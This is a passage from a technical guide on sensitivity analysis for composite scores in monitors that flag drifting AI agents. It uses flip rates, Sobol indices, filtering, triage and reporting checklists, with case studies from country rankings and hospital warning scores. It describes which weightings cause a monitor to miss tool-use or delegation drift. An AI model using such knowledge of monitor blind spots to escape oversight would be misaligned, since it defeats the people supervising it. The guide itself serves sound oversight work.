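The threshold matters at least as much as the range of weights. Suppose the builder resets the threshold for each weighting to give a 1% false-alarm rate, assuming the same normal variation as before and a constant delegation depth. The tool drift alert then occurs under every weighting that gives any weight to tool use or risk, so its flip rate falls from 47% to zero. The average normal score no longer causes an alert under any weighting.

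However, resetting the threshold raises the share of weightings that miss the delegation drift from 3% to about 13%. At the fixed threshold, many weightings with almost no weight on depth still raised an alert, because a large weight on action risk had already put the normal score above 0.20. Resetting the threshold removes those accidental alerts, so the delegation alert is the main concern for a team that recalibrates every time.

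### Which weights would change the decision

Decision analysis has a method closely related to the flip rate. Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998), in *SMAA*, developed stochastic multiobjective acceptability analysis for groups that have to choose between options but can't or won't state their preferences. The method explores all possible weights, without asking the group for any, and finds which would make each option the best. An option's acceptability index is the share of possible weights that make it the best. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) applies the same approach to country rankings, and notes that it can use a uniform distribution when nothing is known about the weights.

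A monitor either raises an alert or does not, so if both methods use the same distribution of weights, the acceptability of the deployed decision is 1 minus its flip rate. For the tool drift alert, acceptability is 53% when all weightings are equally likely.

Lahdelma and colleagues also calculate a central weight vector, which is the average of the weights that support an option. This gives reviewers something more concrete to discuss than a percentage. For the tool drift case at the fixed threshold, the averages are:

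| Decision | Tool use | Action risk | Delegation depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| No alert | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.53 |

On average, the weightings that miss the drift put more than half of the weight on delegation depth. If nobody on the team would defend that, the 47% overstates the practical problem. But not every weighting that misses the drift is close to this average. Equal weights also miss it, and many people would defend those.

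### Varying the formula as well as the weights

The Global Index on Responsible AI scores 135 countries on how they govern AI. Its default weights are 0.6 for government policy, 0.3 for enabling conditions such as the rule of law, and 0.1 for the involvement of civil society. To vary the whole formula, Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI*, used every combination of seven scaling methods, three sets of weights and two aggregation rules. They added five methods based on ranks or pairwise comparisons, for a total of 47 versions. Running every combination is a good alternative to random sampling when each choice has only a few options.

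Countries at the top and bottom of the ranking barely moved, while some in the middle moved a lot. Norway ranked first throughout the published range, and Afghanistan stayed at 133rd or 134th. China, which ranked 42nd, ranged from 40th to 72nd. South Africa, which ranked 77th, ranged from 48th to 79th. Even among the linear versions, about a third of the countries moved by more than ten places.

One likely reason is that countries in the middle often do well on some components and badly on others, so the weights affect them more. Similarly, if the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, a session always triggers an alert when all its signals are above the threshold and never does when all are below it. Changing the weights can therefore flip only sessions with signals on both sides. A log will often contain few of these sessions, and they can be found with a quick filter before any sampling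 starts.

Switching between the usual scaling methods made little difference to the index. Changing the weights mattered more, and replacing the arithmetic mean with a geometric mean mattered most, especially with equal weights. Many countries score zero on some indicators, and a geometric mean penalises such uneven results, even with the constant the test added to soften the effect.

The published ranges leave out the geometric mean. They cover each country's ranks across 15 linear versions, with its highest and lowest ranks removed. Adeleke and colleagues explain that linear versions are easier to interpret and closer to the index's own method. That is reasonable if the index is meant to let strengths offset weaknesses, but the ranges then exclude the choice that changed the results most. Someone building a monitor must also decide whether to include the maximum, or any other rule they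 rejected, in the reported range. They can fairly leave a rule out if they had a reason to reject it before the test, but not because it changed too many alerts.

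## Measuring which choices drive the instability

The flip rate measures how often an alert changes, but not which choices are responsible. Variance decomposition helps identify them by dividing the variation in a result into parts due to each choice alone and parts due to several choices acting together. If an alert disappears in 30% of settings and the aggregation rule causes nearly all of those changes, the team should settle the rule before debating the weights.

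### First-order and total indices

Let $Y$ be the result of interest, such as the score or the alert decision, and let $X_1, \dots, X_k$ be the uncertain choices. If the choices are independent, the variance of $Y$ splits into separate and joint effects:

$$V(Y) = \sum_j V_j + \sum_{j<l} V_{jl} + \dots + V_{12 \dots k}$$

Here $V_j$ is the variance due to choice $j$ alone, $V_{jl}$ is the extra variance due to the interaction of choices $j$ and $l$, and so on. Three choices give 7 terms and twelve give 4,095, so analysts usually report only two numbers for each choice. These are the Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol:

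$$S_j = \frac{V\big(E[Y \mid X_j]\big)}{V(Y)}, \qquad T_j = \frac{E\big[V(Y \mid X_{\sim j})\big]}{V(Y)}$$

where $X_{\sim j}$ means every choice except $j$. The first-order index $S_j$ is the correlation ratio from the section on scaling, so it is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the builder fixed choice $j$. Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2017), in *Is it possible to improve existing sample-based algorithm*, describe the total index $T_j$ as the share that would remain, on average, if the builder fixed everything except choice $j$.

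With three choices, the total index of the first is $S_1 + S_{12} + S_{13} + S_{123}$. The difference between this and its first-order index, $S_1$, measures how much the first choice interacts with the others. A choice with a high first-order index is worth settling early. The builder can leave a choice at its default if its total index is near zero.

For a yes-or-no result, the variance is $F(1-F)$, where $F$ is the flip rate. The indices are shares of that variance, so they don't show how large it is. A choice can have a high total index for an alert that flips in only 0.1% of settings. It makes sense to calculate the flip rate first and decompose the variance only for alerts that flip often enough to matter.

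### The tool drift alert by hand

The sweep section uses eight settings for Fernandez's monitor, with each weight 20% above or below its default. Suppose all eight are equally likely, and let $Y$ be 1 if the tool drift alert disappears and 0 if it stays. The alert disappears in only one setting, where the weights on tool use and action risk are low and the weight on delegation depth is high, so the mean of $Y$ is 1/8 and its variance is 1/8 × 7/8 = 7/64.

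To calculate the first-order index of tool use, we average $Y$ separately over the four settings with a low weight on tool use and the four with a high weight. The averages are 1/4 and 0, because one of the low-weight settings loses the alert and none of the high-weight settings do. Both averages are 1/8 away from the overall mean, so their variance is 1/64. We divide this by the variance of $Y$, which is 7/64, to get an index of 1/7.

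For the total index, we fix the other two weights and vary only the weight on tool use. This weight makes no difference in three of the four combinations of risk and depth. When risk is low and depth is high, it decides the outcome, and the variance is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The average variance over the four combinations is 1/16, or 4/64, so the total index is 4/7.

The other two weights have the same indices. The three first-order indices add up to 3/7, which leaves 4/7 of the variance to interactions. Each pair of weights accounts for 1/7, and the interaction of all three accounts for the remaining 1/7. The total indices add up to 12/7 because each interaction counts towards every weight involved. The alert remained in all six tests of the one-at-a-time sweep, so the sweep would have shown no effect for any weight.

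The first-order index reflects the average reduction in variance from fixing a weight, but fixing it at a particular value can increase the variance. Fixing the weight on tool use at its higher value eliminates the instability, while fixing it at its lower value raises the variance from 0.109 to 0.188, because one in four of the remaining settings loses the alert.

The score itself behaves very differently over the same eight settings:

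| Weight on | Score: first-order | Score: total | Lost alert: first-order | Lost alert: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Action risk | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Delegation depth | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Share due to interactions | 0.7% | | 57% | |

When the other two weights have brought the score close to 0.20, even a small change in the weight on tool use can decide whether the alert appears. A builder who decomposed only the score would miss this and conclude that the weight on tool use hardly matters.

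### The choices behind a technology ranking

Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola brought these methods to composite indicators in *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis Techniques as Tools for the Quality Assessment of Composite Indicators* (2005). They used the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations index that the OECD also uses to compare weighting methods, as their example. They varied the index's construction choices together to find which ones changed the countries' ranks.

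The OECD handbook includes an analysis of this kind for 23 countries. The result $Y$ is the average number of places countries move from their original ranks.

| Choice | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling method | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Leaving out an indicator | 0.148 | 0.435 |
| Aggregation rule | 0.245 | 0.425 |
| Method for setting weights | 0.038 | 0.327 |
| Which expert's weights | 0.068 | 0.402 |

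The aggregation rule had the largest effect on its own, and leaving out an indicator had the largest total effect. The scaling method hardly mattered. The first-order indices add up to only 0.499, so interactions account for half of the variance. The two choices about weights have first-order indices of only 0.04 and 0.07, but their total indices are 0.33 and 0.40. The effect of the weights apparently depends on which indicators they apply to and how the composite index combines them.

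A similar measure for a whole log could be the number of cases whose alert decision differs from the deployed one. Decomposing it shows which choices to settle first overall but can hide differences between alerts, so the alerts with the most serious consequences should have their own decomposition.

### Estimating the indices by sampling

With more choices, or with choices that can take any value in a range, the builder has to estimate the indices from random settings. The standard design uses two tables of settings and swaps one column at a time between them.

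1. Draw two independent tables, $A$ and $B$, each with $N$ rows and $k$ columns. Each row is one complete setting, and each column is one choice.
2. For each choice $j$, copy $A$ and replace column $j$ with the same column from $B$. Call the result $A_B^{(j)}$.
3. Run the monitor on every row of $A$, $B$ and the $k$ mixed tables, which takes $N(k+2)$ runs.
4. Estimate $V(Y)$ from the results for $A$ and $B$.
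5. Calculate the two indices for each choice:

$$T_j \approx \frac{1}{2N\,V(Y)} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[f(A)_i - f\big(A_B^{(j)}\big)_i\Big]^2$$

$$S_j \approx 1 - \frac{1}{2N\,V(Y)} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[f(B)_i - f\big(A_B^{(j)}\big)_i\Big]^2$$

where $f(A)_i$ is the result for row $i$ of $A$. Suppose a row of $A$ multiplies the default weights by 0.82, 0.85 and 0.95, and the matching row of $B$ multiplies them by 1.10, 0.95 and 1.18. Swapping the column for delegation depth gives 0.82, 0.85 and 1.18. The new row differs from the row of $A$ only in the weight on depth, so comparing the two shows the effect of that weight with everything else fixed. Here, both original rows keep the tool drift alert and the mixed row loses it.

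For a yes-or-no result, each squared difference is 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they match. The total index is therefore half the share of pairs that disagree, divided by the variance. In the eight-setting example, redrawing one weight changes the decision in 1/8 of cases, so the index is again (1/16)/(7/64) = 4/7.

Puy, Becker and colleagues (2022), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, tested eight formulas for the total index on randomly generated functions with 3 to 100 inputs. The formula above, which they credit to Jansen, was among the most accurate at ranking the inputs and at estimating the true index values. A builder who needs only the total indices can skip the runs on $B$, which reduces the number of runs to $N(k+1)$. Lo Piano and colleagues tried designs with more than two tables and could not improve on the standard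 practice.

Many software packages use quasi-random numbers, which spread the settings more evenly than ordinary random ones. The builder should take $A$ and $B$ from the left and right halves of a single sequence with $2k$ columns, because running the same sequence twice would make the two tables identical. Quasi-random numbers may help less with alerts. Puy and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ordinary random sampling can be more accurate when high-order interactions matter.

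$N = 1{,}000$ is a reasonable start. With 12 choices it takes 14,000 runs, which is quick if each run only recalculates a weighted sum. To get an uncertainty interval, the builder can draw $N$ row numbers at random with replacement, recalculate the indices from those rows in all the tables, and repeat this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the intervals for the two leading choices overlap heavily, the builder should double $N$ or treat the two as equally important.

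When rerunning a monitor from raw logs takes minutes per setting, Morris screening is a first pass that takes less computation. The statistician Max Morris proposed the method in 1991. It starts from several random settings and changes the choices one after another from each. The average size of the change in the result gives a rough ranking of the choices. With 20 starting points and 12 choices, it takes 20 × (12 + 1) = 260 runs. Because it starts from many different settings, it can detect effects that a one-at-a-time sweep around the defaults would miss.

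For alerts, Morris screening works better on the score's margin above the threshold than on the yes-or-no decision, because the decision may hardly ever change in 260 runs. Lo Piano and colleagues prefer the total index even for screening, because it needs similar sampling and fewer assumptions. That is good advice when each run takes little compute.

### Rare flips

The eight settings put every weight at one end of its range. If each weight is instead drawn uniformly from its range, the tool drift alert disappears less often and the interactions become stronger. The table gives the exact indices, with the weights rescaled after the draw and the threshold kept at 0.20. Each cell lists the values for tool use, action risk and delegation depth, in that order.

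| Range around each default | Settings that lose the alert | First-order indices | Total indices | Share due to interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere within 20% | 0.8% | 0.01, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.63, 0.88, 0.88 | 89% |
| Anywhere within 50% | 21% | 0.02, 0.27, 0.26 | 0.22, 0.71, 0.69 | 45% |

Within the 20% range, the alert disappears only when several weights are unfavourable at once, so the value of any single weight usually explains very little. Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021), in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, describe the same pattern in engineering, where the yes-or-no result is whether a system fails. One of their examples adds three independent standard normal inputs and checks whether the sum exceeds a threshold. The first-order indices add up to about 0.65 when the sum exceeds the threshold half the time,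 and to about 0.17 when it does so 1% of the time.

Rare flips also make the estimates noisy. With $N = 1{,}000$ and the 20% range, only about eight rows of $A$ lose the alert, and redrawing the weight on tool use changes the decision in about ten rows. The random error in the second count alone is roughly 30%. Reducing it to 5% requires about 40,000 rows, or 200,000 runs with three weights. The first-order estimates have an error of roughly 0.2 at $N = 1{,}000$, so the estimate will often be negative when the true value is 0.05.

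If that many runs would take too long, the builder can concentrate them on settings near the threshold. *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) does this with importance sampling, which draws more settings from the region where failures occur and corrects for the extra draws. The method in *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (2023) needs only the settings that fail, because the chance of failure at a given value of a choice depends on how much more common that value is among failing settings than among all settings.

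Decomposing the margin as well as the decision is sometimes a simpler solution. The margin varies in every setting, so a few hundred rows are often enough for stable estimates. But it can't replace the decision, because it behaves like the score and hides most of the interactions.

The two rows of the table also show how much the indices depend on the assumed range. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018) describes a way to check this without running the model again. The method gives the existing runs different weights, as if the settings had come from a slightly different distribution, and looks for the change that moves the indices most. If a flip is rare, the builder would need plenty of flipped settings in the original sample, since reweighting can't create new ones.

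### Weights that add up to 1

The standard reading of the indices assumes independent choices, but weights that add up to 1 are not independent. In a monitor with three signals, any two weights determine the third. If the builder fixes two of them, the third cannot vary, so every weight has a total index of zero.

The weights still matter. When all weightings are equally likely, 47% of them miss the tool drift, and the weight on delegation depth has a first-order index of 0.78. Hart and Gremaud explain that when inputs are dependent, an input's total index still measures the error in the best prediction of the result from the other inputs, as a fraction of the result's variance. That error is zero for a weight that the others determine.

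Mazo (2026), in *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis*, builds the whole theory from this property and defines the indices without assuming independence. In Mazo's terms, each weight here is superfluous on its own, although the three together determine the result. The definition is consistent, but it doesn't help a builder who wants to know which weight to discuss first.

Dependence can also come from rules about which settings are allowed, such as a rule that tool use must have at least as much weight as action risk. *Sobol' indices for problems defined in non-rectangular domains* (2016) extends the indices to inputs with inequality constraints like this one.

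An input's first-order index can exceed its total index only when the inputs are dependent, and this can happen even for a simple sum. If two signals have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, each has a first-order index of 0.75 and a total index of 0.25 for their sum. With a correlation of −0.30, the first-order index is 0.35 and the total index is 0.65.

*The Token Efficiency Index* (Wong, Das and Dhami, 2026) presents a composite score for how efficiently organisations spend money on AI models. One of its three metrics, which measures how often an organisation reuses text it has paid to store, had a first-order index of 0.69, above its total index of 0.48. Wong and colleagues attribute this anomaly to the metric's correlation of −0.30 with another metric, and advise readers to treat the indices as approximate.

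Their explanation is doubtful because their procedure draws each metric separately, which makes the sampled metrics independent even if the real ones are correlated. The correlation in the real data is also negative, which in a simple sum would push the first-order index below the total index. Estimation error seems more likely. In the real data, 36 of the 39 organisations score above 90, so a few low scores may account for most of the variance, much as a few flips do for a rare alert. Wong and colleagues give no sample size or uncertainty interval with the indices. A builder who samples choices independently and finds a first-order index above the total index should increase $N$ before looking for another cause.

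The correlation does cause a different problem, because independent draws can produce combinations of metrics that real organisations rarely have. A similar problem would arise if a builder applied the column swaps directly to weights that add up to 1. Most of the mixed rows would no longer add up to 1, so the indices would describe settings the monitor never uses.

### Ways to handle dependent weights

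The easiest remedy is to draw independent raw weights and rescale them inside the monitor, as in the examples with 20% and 50% ranges. The column swaps then apply to the raw weights. This also works for the Dirichlet distribution. To make all weightings equally likely, the builder draws a number $u$ between 0 and 1 for each signal, uses $-\ln u$ as that signal's raw weight, and divides each raw weight by the sum of all the raw weights.

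The next table shows the exact indices for the tool drift alert when all weightings are equally likely.

| Signal | Final weight: first-order | Final weight: total | Raw weight: first-order | Raw weight: total | Shapley effect of final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.07 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Action risk | 0.34 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Delegation depth | 0.78 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.52 |

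The indices for the raw weights have their usual meaning, and delegation depth is the most important by this measure. They measure something slightly different, though, because changing one raw weight also changes the other two final weights, as usually happens when somebody edits a weight and rescales the rest.

Another option is to treat all the weights as one group and swap their columns together, so that each row keeps a valid set of weights. *On weighted Poincaré inequalities for multivariate Liouville distributions* (2026) defines total indices for such groups, requiring independence between groups but not within them. With four groups, for the weights, scaling, aggregation rule and threshold, the design takes only $6N$ runs, however many signals the monitor has. It shows whether the weights matter more than the scaling, but not which weight matters most. The paper also describes derivative-based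 upper bounds on the total index that take less computation, but these don't suit alert decisions, which are constant except where the score crosses the threshold.

Shapley effects can assign shares to individual weights even when the weights are dependent. They come from a method in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. For each choice, the calculation considers every order in which the builder could fix the choices, and averages the extra variance that fixing this one explains. With three independent choices, the first one's share is

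$$\mathrm{Sh}_1 = S_1 + \tfrac{1}{2} S_{12} + \tfrac{1}{2} S_{13} + \tfrac{1}{3} S_{123}$$

In the eight-setting example, this gives 1/7 + 1/14 + 1/14 + 1/21 = 1/3 for each weight. Shapley effects add up to 1 and are never negative, which makes them easy to report, but they merge separate and joint effects. Three weights that never interacted could also have shares of 1/3 each, so you can't tell from the shares whether a one-at-a-time sweep would have missed the problem.

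They can also require a lot of computation. The full sampling algorithm that Il Idrissi and colleagues describe needs a number of runs proportional to $k!\,(k-1)$ for $k$ choices, which is 12 for three choices and about 5.3 billion for twelve. Using a random selection of the possible orders takes fewer runs but loses some accuracy. Il Idrissi and colleagues also give a method that finds similar settings in one existing sample instead of running new ones.

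For most monitors, independent raw weights are probably enough. Shapley effects make more sense when the weights depend on each other in a way the builder can't remove by rescaling, for example because experts give high weights to the same two signals.

### Comparing the settings that keep and lose the alert

Monte Carlo filtering reuses the random settings from the flip-rate test, so it needs no new runs, and it doesn't require variance decomposition. The builder separates the settings that keep the alert from those that lose it, then compares the values of each choice in the two groups. A common measure of the difference is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the shares of the two groups at or below any one value of the choice. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

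For the tool drift alert with a 50% range, the table shows the average raw weight in each group as a multiple of its default.

| Weight on | Alert kept | Alert lost | Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| Action risk | 1.07 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Delegation depth | 0.93 | 1.28 | 0.55 |

The ranking agrees with the total indices, and the comparison also shows the direction of each effect, which Sobol indices don't. The alert tends to disappear when the weight on action risk is about 28% below its default and the weight on delegation depth is about 28% above. This gives reviewers a more useful starting point for discussion than a total index of 0.71.

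Filtering also works with dependent weights, because it only describes the settings in each group. But if two weights are correlated, both may differ between the groups even when only one affects the alert.

Comparing one choice at a time can also miss an interaction. Suppose an alert disappears whenever exactly one of two independent yes-or-no options is on, and each option is on half the time. Each option is then on in half of the settings where the alert remains and half of those where it disappears, so both Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances are zero. Both first-order indices are also zero, but both total indices are 1. When a choice has a high total index and a small Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the builder should plot it against each of the other choices and mark the settings where the alert disappears.

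## Acting on alerts that depend on the weights, and documenting the score

Once a builder knows which alerts depend on the weights, the simplest response is to handle those cases differently. A case is firm if all plausible weightings raise an alert or if none do. The other cases are disputed, and a person should review them before any drastic action against the agent.

Machine learning has a similar method for classifiers, which *Derivative free optimization via repeated classification* (2018) calls the consistent selective strategy. It classifies a case only if every rule that fits the labelled examples perfectly gives the same answer, and otherwise abstains. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) cites an argument that this strategy abstains least among those that never make a mistake. Checking that all the rules agree can be difficult, but the corner check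 does it exactly for a weighted sum with a fixed threshold.

The guarantee against mistakes assumes that one of the candidate rules is perfect, which is unlikely for any weighting of three signals. All the weightings also share the same signals and baseline, so they can all make the same mistake.

Requiring all plausible weightings to agree can also leave too many cases disputed. *Learning to Abstain From Uninformative Data* (2023) cites a known result in which this strategy selects no cases at all. Fernandez's monitor comes close to this if every non-negative weighting counts as plausible. Even normal work is then disputed, because a few weightings raise an alert on it. A team could relax the rule and call an alert firm when at most 5% of weightings disagree. The tool drift alert would then be firm if the weights can vary by 20% (a flip rate of 0.8%) and disputed if they can vary by 50%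 (a flip rate of 21%).

### A triage example

The numbers in this example are invented. A monitor scores 1,000 sessions a day, 12 of which contain a real incident, and a reviewer needs 15 minutes per session.

| Group | Sessions | Real incidents | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm alert | 12 | 6 | 3 hours |
| Alert, disputed | 18 | 3 | 4.5 hours |
| No alert, disputed | 40 | 2 | 10 hours |
| Firm non-alert | 930 | 1 | 232.5 hours |

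Reviewing the monitor's 30 alerts takes 7.5 hours and finds 9 of the 12 incidents. Reviewing the disputed non-alerts as well takes another 10 hours and finds two more. Skipping all the disputed cases would leave only 3 hours of work, but the team would miss half the incidents.

The distinction matters most when an alert triggers an automatic action. If the monitor pauses an agent on every alert, it wrongly pauses 21 agents a day. Pausing only on firm alerts reduces that to 6, although three agents with real incidents keep running until a reviewer reaches them. No plausible weighting would catch the incident among the firm non-alerts, so finding it would probably take a new signal.

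### Reducing the number of disputed cases

Labelled cases can narrow the range of weights, because each one rules out the weightings that misclassify it. Suppose reviewers agree that Fernandez's monitor should raise an alert for tool drift and delegation drift but not for normal work. At a threshold of 0.20, these three labels rule out 47.5%, 3.0% and 9.5% of all possible weightings, respectively. The three groups don't overlap, so 40% remain.

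Picking one of the remaining weightings and ignoring the rest would be a mistake. *Robust stochastic sorting with interacting criteria hierarchically structured* (2020) calls such a choice "unjustified or at least arbitrary", because models that agree on the labelled cases can disagree on new ones. It keeps all the compatible models and separates necessary classifications, which every model gives, from possible ones, which at least one model gives.

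In Fernandez's monitor, any later session whose signals are all at least as high as those in the labelled tool drift becomes a firm alert, because raising a signal never lowers a weighted sum. A milder session with signals of 0.22, 0.32 and 0 remains disputed. If labels settled half of the 58 disputed cases in the triage example, they would save over seven hours a day, but reviewers would miss any incidents among the new firm non-alerts. A wrong label also excludes good weightings, and contradictory labels may exclude all of them.

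Merging redundant signals leaves fewer weights to dispute. If the builder combines tool use and action risk in their current proportions, the tool drift alert depends only on how much weight delegation depth should have. The alert disappears if that is more than 31% of the total.

Merging this way doesn't change the default score, but it hides which of the two signals moved. Dropping one of them is riskier, because the other may not show the same change. Fernandez gives reading a file and running a safe query the same risk rating of 0.10, so an agent that switched entirely from one to the other would change its tool-use signal but not its mean risk.

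A separate trigger protects a signal that the sum would dilute, but it has drawbacks, which researchers have measured in hospitals. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) adds up points for abnormal vital signs, such as heart rate and breathing rate. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* (Baeyens, Haegdorens and colleagues, 2025) compared NEWS with a version for frail older patients, using data from 511 patients in three Belgian hospitals.

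Alerting at a NEWS total of 5 or more produced 523 alerts and detected 30.3% of the observations taken in the 12 hours before a patient deteriorated. Adding an alert for any single vital sign with the maximum 3 points raised these figures to 879 alerts and 35.7%. The published precision figures imply that only about 34 of the 356 extra alerts were correct. With the geriatric score, each additional detection required about 14 more alarms, 13 of them false.

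Some increase in alarms was inevitable because the threshold for the total stayed at 5, but the trade-off was poor enough that Baeyens and colleagues recommend leaving the extra trigger out of the standard alert. They suggest that nurses instead recheck all vital signs immediately when one is extreme. An AI monitor could similarly run an automatic second check before alerting a person, unless the possible harm is too fast or too serious to allow the delay.

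The most drastic option is to drop the composite and give each signal its own limit. The hospital evidence for this is mixed. *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients* compared the two approaches in 1,586 emergency patients. Neither the single-parameter system nor any NEWS2 cutoff predicted outcomes well. The single-parameter system was more strongly associated with death and with critical care in the emergency department, while a NEWS2 score above 4 was most strongly associated with admission to intensive care.

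*A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration* reports that separate triggers outperformed NEWS, but partly attributes this to a lower activation threshold. A composite with a lower threshold would also have raised earlier alerts, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from dropping the sum. In a monitor, the main drawback of separate limits is that, like a maximum, they miss more cases than a sum does when several signals each deviate slightly.

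### Whether to combine the signals at all

Statisticians have long argued about whether to combine indicators at all. The OECD handbook leaves the question open and quotes Sharpe's 2004 description of two camps. Aggregators believe a summary figure can capture something real and is very useful for getting attention. Non-aggregators would stop at a good set of separate indicators, mainly because they consider the weights arbitrary.

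The handbook says that a composite is easier to interpret than many separate indicators and can track progress over time, among other advantages. For a monitor, the best argument is probably that reviewers need to decide which sessions to read first. Five hundred sessions with twelve signals each have no natural order, but a single score lets a team rank them and send the highest-scoring ones to its most experienced reviewers.

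But the handbook warns that composites can invite simplistic conclusions and that people can misuse them if the construction isn't transparent. It also says that weights "are essentially value judgements", whichever method produces them. An operator who sees only a score of 0.22 can't notice or challenge those judgements.

Supporters of composite scores can argue that showing the signals separately doesn't remove the judgement. A reviewer who looks at twelve signals to decide which case to open first is still weighing them, but without writing the weights down, and a colleague may weigh them differently. Setting a limit for each signal is also a value judgement. A formula can at least be tested and corrected. For example, the Human Development Index switched to a geometric mean in 2010 after critics objected that a high value on one component could fully offset a low value on another.

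Non-aggregators can still fairly reply that a limit on one signal has a meaning of its own. A limit that gives a 0.5% false-alarm rate for delegation depth stays the same when somebody adds a fourth signal, whereas the effect of a weight depends on everything else in the sum. A person can also judge the same deviation differently depending on whether the agent summarises documents or transfers money.

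The economist Amartya Sen once criticized aggregation but changed his position because of the attention and debate that the Human Development Index attracted. That argument matters little for a monitor, whose reviewers are already paying attention. Aggregation seems right for ordering a queue, where a badly chosen weight mostly causes delay. The case against it is stronger when the score alone would shut an agent down or clear it, because the mistake may go unnoticed. A sensible arrangement is to rank cases by the composite score and show the separate signals to whoever makes the decision.

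The OECD accepts composites without objectively correct weights as long as the whole process is transparent. Transparency seems necessary but not sufficient, since people can also document bad weights.

### What to report beside the score

The minimum is each signal's value, weight and contribution to the score. It also helps to report whether the risk is concentrated in a few signals. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, propose a measure of this for a framework that scores an agent's actions on dimensions such as consent, privacy and reversibility. With weights that add up to 1, their concentration coefficient is

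$$C = 200\,\sigma, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i (x_i - S)^2}$$

where $S$ is the composite score. If every signal lies between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ can't exceed 0.5, so $C$ runs from 0 to 100. Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend a targeted review of the outliers when the score is low but concentrated, and broad safeguards when it is high and evenly spread. They don't give a cutoff for high concentration.

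The same $\sigma$ also limits how far changes in the weights can move the score. If each weight changes by a fraction $\delta_i$ and the total stays at 1, the score changes by $\sum_i w_i \delta_i (x_i - S)$. The size of that change is at most $\sigma$ times the typical size of the $\delta_i$ (their root mean square, weighted by $w_i$). Dividing the score's distance to the threshold by $\sigma$ therefore gives the smallest typical size of the $\delta_i$ that could bring the score to the threshold.

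| Case | Score | Concentration | Change in weights needed to reach 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work | 0.147 | 19 | 56% |
| Tool drift | 0.219 | 27 | 14% |
| Delegation drift | 0.397 | 70 | 56% |

Delegation drift has by far the most concentrated risk, but its alert is much less sensitive to the weights than the tool drift alert because its score is further from the threshold. Concentration alone is therefore a poor guide to which alerts are sensitive to the weights.

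The concentration can also understate a problem in a signal with a small weight. If a signal with a weight of 0.02 is at its maximum and all the others are zero, the concentration is 28, about the same as for tool drift. The report should therefore also name the highest signal.

The score also needs an interval, because the signals are estimates from a limited number of actions. Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, show why the interval calculation has to include correlations. In one example, they multiplied the scores of two models, 0.913 and 0.906, to get a composite of 0.827. Both scores came from the same 300 test cases. They resampled those cases 2,000 times, recalculated both scores each time, and found a correlation of 0.712 between the two scores.

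The resulting 95% interval was 0.787 to 0.867. Assuming independence gave 0.796 to 0.857, which is 23.6% too narrow. Sokolov and colleagues pass a system if the whole interval is above the threshold, fail it if the whole interval is below, and otherwise call the result undecided. At a threshold of 0.79, the system would pass if the analyst assumed independence, but the correct result is undecided.

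Negative correlations make intervals that assume independence too wide. In simulations where the true score was known, 95% intervals that assumed independence contained it between 80.2% and 99.8% of the time, compared with 94.1% to 97.1% for intervals from joint resampling.

The tool drift score is 0.219 ± 0.044 under the variation assumed earlier for Fernandez's monitor, which includes a correlation of 0.7 between tool use and risk. Ignoring the correlation narrows the interval to ± 0.034. Both intervals include the threshold of 0.20.

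This interval covers random variation with the weights held fixed. The range across plausible weights should be reported separately, and it runs from 0.184 to 0.253 if each weight can move by 0.10. More data would narrow the interval but not the range, which shrinks only when people agree more closely on the weights.

Sokolov and colleagues also propose a signed certificate to accompany the score. It lists the model and data versions, the component estimates and their covariance, the interval, and the method and settings that produced it. Their example has a recalibration date 90 days after issue.

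### A checklist for reviewing a composite score

| Item | Evidence that would satisfy a reviewer | Common sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | A list of the deviations to detect, with at least one signal for each | The team chose signals because they were already in the logs |
| Baseline | Its dates, model version and number of independent sessions | It updates automatically and absorbs drift |
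| Scaling | Each signal's normal average and how often it reaches its cap | Normal work already scores close to the threshold |
| Aggregation rule | Detection rates for concentrated and spread-out deviations, at the same false-alarm rate | Nobody tried anything except a weighted sum |
| Weights | Who chose them, why, and a plausible range set before seeing the results | Precise weights with no stated reason |
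| Influence | Each signal's measured influence on normal sessions and on incidents | The documentation treats weights as shares of importance |
| Threshold | A false-alarm rate for the complete alert rule, with the number of normal sessions behind it | The threshold is older than the weights or comes from another system |
| Robustness | A flip rate for each important alert, and a corner check where it applies | Only a one-at-a-time sweep or an overall average |
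| Disputed cases | A written routing rule, with review times and outcomes | Disputed alerts trigger automatic action or sit unread |
| Reporting | Signal values, concentration, an interval that includes correlations, and the range across weights | A single score to three decimal places |
| Recalibration | An expiry date and a list of changes that require a new calibration | The model has changed since the last one |
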